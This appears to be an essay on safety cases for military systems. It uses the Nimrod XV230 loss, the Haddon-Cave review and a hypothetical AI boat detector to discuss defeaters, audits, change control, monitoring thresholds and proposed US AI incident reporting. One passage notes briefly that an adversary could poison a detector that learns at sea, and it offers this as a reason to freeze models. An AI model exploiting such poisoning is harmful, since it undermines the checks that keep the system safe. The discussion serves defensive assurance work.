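The fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank valve during in-flight refuelling, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. The valve and the hot-air duct that ignited the fuel both worked as designed, and the crew and maintainers had done their jobs correctly. The danger arose because the valve was just ahead of the duct, and a hazard analysis should find that kind of hazard.

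UK rules had required a safety case for military aircraft since September 2002, and the Nimrod's was complete by 2005. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's project team drew it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* page. The table compares the safety case with the facts in the manual.

| In the safety case | In the aircraft |
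|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the zone | The zone had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | Some insulation was missing or in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |
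| No mention of the danger from the valve ahead of the duct | Earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape there and re-enter the fuselage further back |

Simple checks would have exposed several of these errors. An engineer could have looked for the fire suppression system, and any crew could have explained when the duct was in use. If the leak figure is a rate for the whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying continuously. But operators at RAF Kinloss did not know the original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

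The contractor's reports also left over 30 per cent of the hazards unclassified and 40 per cent open, which independent scrutiny should have challenged. In 2004 BAE gave officials and QinetiQ a "misleading impression" of its assessment of the hot-air piping, according to News Sniffer's archived press report *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*. Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the fleet had flown for 30 years.

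Haddon-Cave's report made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. It proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases", which Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* summarises as succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The Ministry kept the name "safety case". Shorter documents are easier to check, but even a one-page case could describe a fire suppression system that did not exist. The proposal also called for involving crews and maintainers, which is probably more valuable than shortening the documents.

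### Whether safety cases work

Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general. He found that their writers tend to argue that a system is safe instead of asking why it might not be, which makes the cases self-fulfilling. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Loba and colleagues describe the related danger that engineers collect evidence first and then build the argument around it. Engineers working this way could easily include the boat detector's average score of 98.9 per cent in a safety case, although nobody who started from the danger to skiffs would have asked for it.

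Tim Kelly, a specialist in safety arguments at the University of York, had already described similar problems in an article that Haddon-Cave recommended. One is the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after the design is finished and use to excuse its faults. Another is the large coloured diagram that makes a weak argument look impressive. Kelly thinks good practice can prevent these problems, and he wants teams to start early, analyse the particular system in depth and have their work reviewed by people with the skill to challenge it.

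The Military Aviation Authority defends safety cases by arguing that detailed rules tend to be written after accidents and to lag behind technology, whereas a safety case makes the operator, who understands the system, responsible for showing that it is safe. This argument is particularly strong for learned components, because they have few settled rules to follow.

Neither reply shows that safety cases prevent accidents. If people blame every failure on a badly written safety case, no accident can count as evidence against the method. In its audits, the regulator found that people in military aviation had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case, and that many cases stored evidence without connecting it to a claim. These findings describe the quality of safety cases but don't show how they affect accident rates.

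Measuring that effect would be difficult. Commercial aviation divides its safety arguments between manufacturers, maintainers and airlines, but it also operates in a much more stable environment than military aviation, so comparing their accident rates would reveal little about the effect of the safety arguments. Comparing similar fleets would take a long time. Suppose good safety cases cut fatal accidents from one every five years to one every ten. The chance of a decade without a fatal accident would rise only from 14 to 37 per cent, so such a decade would be modest evidence that the safety cases worked. It would be quicker to plant errors in copies of a safety case and count how many of them reviewers found using different methods. This would at least test whether the methods help people notice errors such as a missing fire suppression system.

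### Looking for reasons to disbelieve the argument

**Search for defeaters.** Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a video of the detector missing a skiff. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as a trial in which every skiff was the same colour. A team can find more of both by writing a counter-case, which argues that the vessel is unsafe. It would help to assign the counter-case to people who would not be worse off if it succeeded.

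If the team cannot remove a defeater before a milestone, it should record the gap as an assurance deficit and decide whether to continue with a limit on use, which ASEMS calls a caveat. The person approving a caveat should ask how operators will learn about it, how it will be enforced, whether it adds a hazard and whether it could interact with other caveats. For example, one caveat might keep the vessel away from the moorings and another might keep it out of the ferry channel, leaving too little room to avoid a yacht. The project should also plan how to remove each caveat, or temporary limits may become permanent.

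**The safety case needs an independent audit.** Haddon-Cave found that audits tend to examine the process instead of the substance. He quoted earlier evidence from a former railway inspector that auditors follow paper trails and seldom ask whether the safety case is adequate. An auditor of the vessel should therefore also go aboard, look through the camera and talk to fishermen.

Spot checks can reveal a safety case with many errors. If 20 of 400 factual statements are false, an auditor who checks 30 at random has about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one false statement. If only one is false, the chance is under 8 per cent, so the auditor should also check the statements on which the argument most depends.

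**State confidence separately from risk.** Suppose the trial gives 95 per cent confidence in a miss rate of no more than one in 1,000, provided that the boats were representative. If reviewers put the chance that they were not at 10 per cent, and treat both figures as probabilities, then

overall confidence ≥ 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855

Reviewers will rarely have good evidence for the 10 per cent. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this kind of calculation a research topic and expect many teams to make a qualitative judgement instead. The two statements still need to be separate, because a high risk that the team knows accurately calls for a better design, while a low estimate with little support calls for more evidence.

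Their example of an automated car illustrates the difference. Drivers took over, or the system disengaged, 110 times in 1.4 million miles. From these records, the team could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the car would have at most 89 crashes per million miles, compared with about 2 for conventional vehicles in the United States. The car might be much safer than that, but the team could not show it from the disengagement records.

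### A defeater for the boat detector

An auditor might notice that most of the skiffs in the trial were near orange buoys, which could mean that the detector is using the buoys to recognise skiffs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector reports low wooden skiffs in bright sun early enough |
| Defeater | It may depend on the orange buoys near the skiffs |
| Kind | Undercutting: the trial results are genuine but may not apply elsewhere |
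| Test | Forty approaches to skiffs beside buoys and forty to the same skiffs in open water, alternating on the same days |
| Evidence that would remove it | No misses, and an average first-report distance in open water within 20 metres of the distance beside buoys |
| Evidence that would confirm it | Much later reports in open water, or reports of skiffs where there are only buoys |
| Caveat until then | No patrols in low, bright sun |

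The limit for these skiffs is one miss in 3,000 encounters, stricter than the overall limit of one in 1,000. Forty approaches are far too few to check it, so the test compares distances instead. A good result would remove only the doubt about buoys, so the team would still need the thousands of skiff encounters calculated earlier, or another way to protect the skiffs.

### What makes a safety case out of date

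A safety case can become invalid even if nobody edits it. The Ministry of Defence's current guidance on equipment safety, *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), advises updating the safety case after any "material change" to the understanding, risk profile, design or operation of the equipment, and reviewing it at least every two years.

| Change | What it undermines | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The trial results belong to the old weights | Test old and new abilities, then run fresh trials |
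| New camera or processor | The installed detector may not behave like the tested one | Repeat verification on the new equipment |
| New sea area | The data, traffic figures and collision limits describe another harbour | Survey the new area and recalculate the limits |
| Changed tactics | The assumptions about speed, hours or route | Repeat the hazard analysis |
| Drifting data | The boats or conditions no longer resemble the training data | Compare recent data with the original survey |

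A seemingly trivial change of tactics can make the required detection range too short. If a commander raises the patrol speed from 8 to 10 metres a second, the vessel needs 205 metres to stop instead of 135. To stay 100 metres from a skiff approaching at 8 metres a second, the vessel must then detect it at about 618 metres, well beyond the required 500.

Commanders sometimes have good reasons to operate outside the safety case. In these cases, the Ministry advises that a commanding officer should hold a formal written dispensation from the chain of command, or from the operating duty holder if there is one. This general guidance partly settles who could authorise the night patrol described earlier.

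### Controlling a change to the detector

Adelard's adaptation template divides the argument for a change into three claims: the agreed change is adequate, the team implements and deploys it correctly, and the organisation has suitable arrangements for managing changes. Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend comparing the risk of an update with the risk of leaving the system alone. The steps for retraining the detector to recognise jet-skis better might be as follows:

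1. **Agree the change.** The team defines what should improve and what must not get worse. It also checks the effect on other parts, since more reports of jet-skis could mean more sudden turns.
2. **Plan the evidence.** The team decides which tests to repeat before it starts retraining, so that the necessary data will be available.
3. **Build and test the new version.** The team handles changes to conventional code separately, because it can still trace them.
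4. **Release it in stages.** Two vessels might use the new version for a month before the other 48 receive it. During that time, the team must check that vessels with different versions can operate safely together.
5. **Update the safety case.** An accountable person approves the revised argument, and the navy keeps records that would let investigators identify the version involved in an accident.

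Regression tests check that a new version has not lost an ability the old one had. Bloomfield and colleagues expect such tests to show the same level of performance, but average performance can hide new failures. Suppose the old detector misses 110 boats in 10,000, and the new one finds 70 of those but misses 40 that the old one found. The new version misses fewer boats in total, 80 instead of 110, but somebody still needs to examine the 40 new failures.

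Running both versions on the same pictures also makes small groups more informative. Suppose the versions disagree on 10 pictures of inflatable boats, and the old version is right on 9 of them. If each version were equally likely to be right whenever they disagreed, the chance of the old one winning at least 9 would be

(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 0.011

or about 1 per cent. That is a good reason to stop the release, even if the overall score has improved.

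The template also covers changes from outside the project. Component failures and attacks may need an immediate response, security updates take longer, and new laws or obsolete parts take longer still. Each needs a process and a responsible person. The framework for managing changes may itself need to change, and Bloomfield and colleagues limit how many levels of such change the argument covers. The template is a useful checklist, but the project team must still decide how much regression testing is enough.

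### Monitoring with thresholds

The Nimrod's maintenance records already contained evidence against the leak figure. A monitoring plan can prevent this failure by attaching a measurement, a threshold and an action to every important assumption in the safety case. Loba and colleagues similarly treat continuous maintenance as a phase in the life of a safety argument, with mechanisms for monitoring and updating the argument after deployment.

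Suppose watchers on the harbour wall record 500 boats a month that the detector should report. If the detector missed one boat in 1,000, the highest rate allowed, it would miss one every two months on average. The navy could investigate after two misses in a month and restrict the vessel to 3 metres a second after three. The table shows how often each response would occur, assuming misses are independent.

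| True miss rate | Chance of at least two misses in a month | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 200 | 71% | 46% |
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 88% |

These thresholds detect a tenfold deterioration quickly but could take several months to detect a fivefold one. The navy should therefore also track the distance at which the detector first reports each boat, since a scratched lens might shorten the average distance before the detector misses a boat.

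### Why models should not learn on patrol

The Military Aviation Authority's AI notice recommends freezing a model before use, and early civil aviation methods also cover only learning that finishes before deployment. This is largely because statistical evidence from a trial applies only to the set of weights tested. If a detector changes every night, a trial of 2,995 encounters with one version is not a test of the version in use the next day.

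A detector that learns at sea also lacks reliable labels. If it misses a skiff and nobody corrects it, the image may be added to the new training data labelled as empty water. An adversary could exploit this by repeatedly showing the detector a boat it misclassifies. In a fleet of 50 vessels, each detector would learn from different images, leaving 50 different versions to test and maintain.

For changes too frequent to review individually, Adelard's template suggests continuous checks by a safety monitor and stated limits on how much parameters may change. This could work for a small adjustment to camera brightness. It is much less convincing for the whole detector, because small changes to many weights can alter its behaviour unpredictably and the radar monitor cannot protect most wooden skiffs. The navy can instead collect pictures at sea, retrain the detector ashore and release a new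 frozen version.

### Updates in days and reviews in months

Even when versions are frozen, a contractor may be able to retrain the detector in a few days, while a full safety review takes months. The Ministry of Defence expects organisations to evaluate, risk-assess, approve and document major software changes. Its guidance also recommends a team from several disciplines, training for the people affected and a safety review before the equipment is restarted. Retraining should count as a major change because it can alter every weight, even if the ordinary code stays the same.

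Delay can also be dangerous. Suppose a newly discovered fault raises the vessel's collision rate from one to five per million hours, and reviewing the repair will take 1,000 operating hours. The repair might restore the original rate, but there is a chance p that it contains a worse fault and raises the rate to 50. Releasing it immediately gives an expected rate, per million hours, of

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 50 = 1 + 49p

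This is lower than five only if p is less than about 8 per cent. The navy can often do better than either option by restricting patrols in the affected conditions while it tests the repair.

Preparing tests in advance can also make them faster. The navy could run stored video from the original trials through each new version overnight. This would reveal many of the abilities a version had lost, but it could not replace trials at sea, because a different detection might have put the vessel on a course the video does not show. The X-62A team could change agents within hours because independent safety trips limited the consequences. A project with weaker protection has less reason to expect the same speed.

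US legislation reflects the same pressure. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the House Armed Services Committee's summary of the following year's bill, includes a proposal for a framework to deploy models rapidly on the department's enterprise AI platforms. Another proposal would require rules for "rapid revalidation" of autonomous weapons and of AI that materially influences decisions about using force. The summary does not specify how much evidence rapid revalidation would need, and the amount of evidence matters more for safety than the time limit.

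### The proposed US incident reports

Monitoring one project's system cannot reveal a fault that has appeared only in another's. The same draft US bill proposed a programme to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Department of Defense. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein found that no existing federal programme monitored AI incidents comprehensively.

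A reportable incident would include an AI system causing unintended harm, behaving in a way that foreseeably could, operating outside approved guardrails, or suffering a material loss of performance. If the example vessel were American, the detector's failure to spot a skiff could therefore count even if the skiff passed safely. A vulnerability would include any exploitable weakness or systemic problem that could create a safety risk, such as the detector overlooking a boat because of a marking.

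Military staff, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could make protected disclosures. Wiley Rein considered the definitions extremely broad and noted that the draft did not make clear who would have to report. The protection for contractors was also narrow, since it would prevent adverse contract action only "on the basis of that report alone". The firm thought contractors might become reluctant to share unfinished models with the government. That would be a real drawback, although reports about unfinished models could also prevent the most harm.

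The subcommittee published its proposal in May 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress still had to negotiate and pass the authorisation act after the midterm elections, and disputes over defence spending and Iran made the act's future uncertain.
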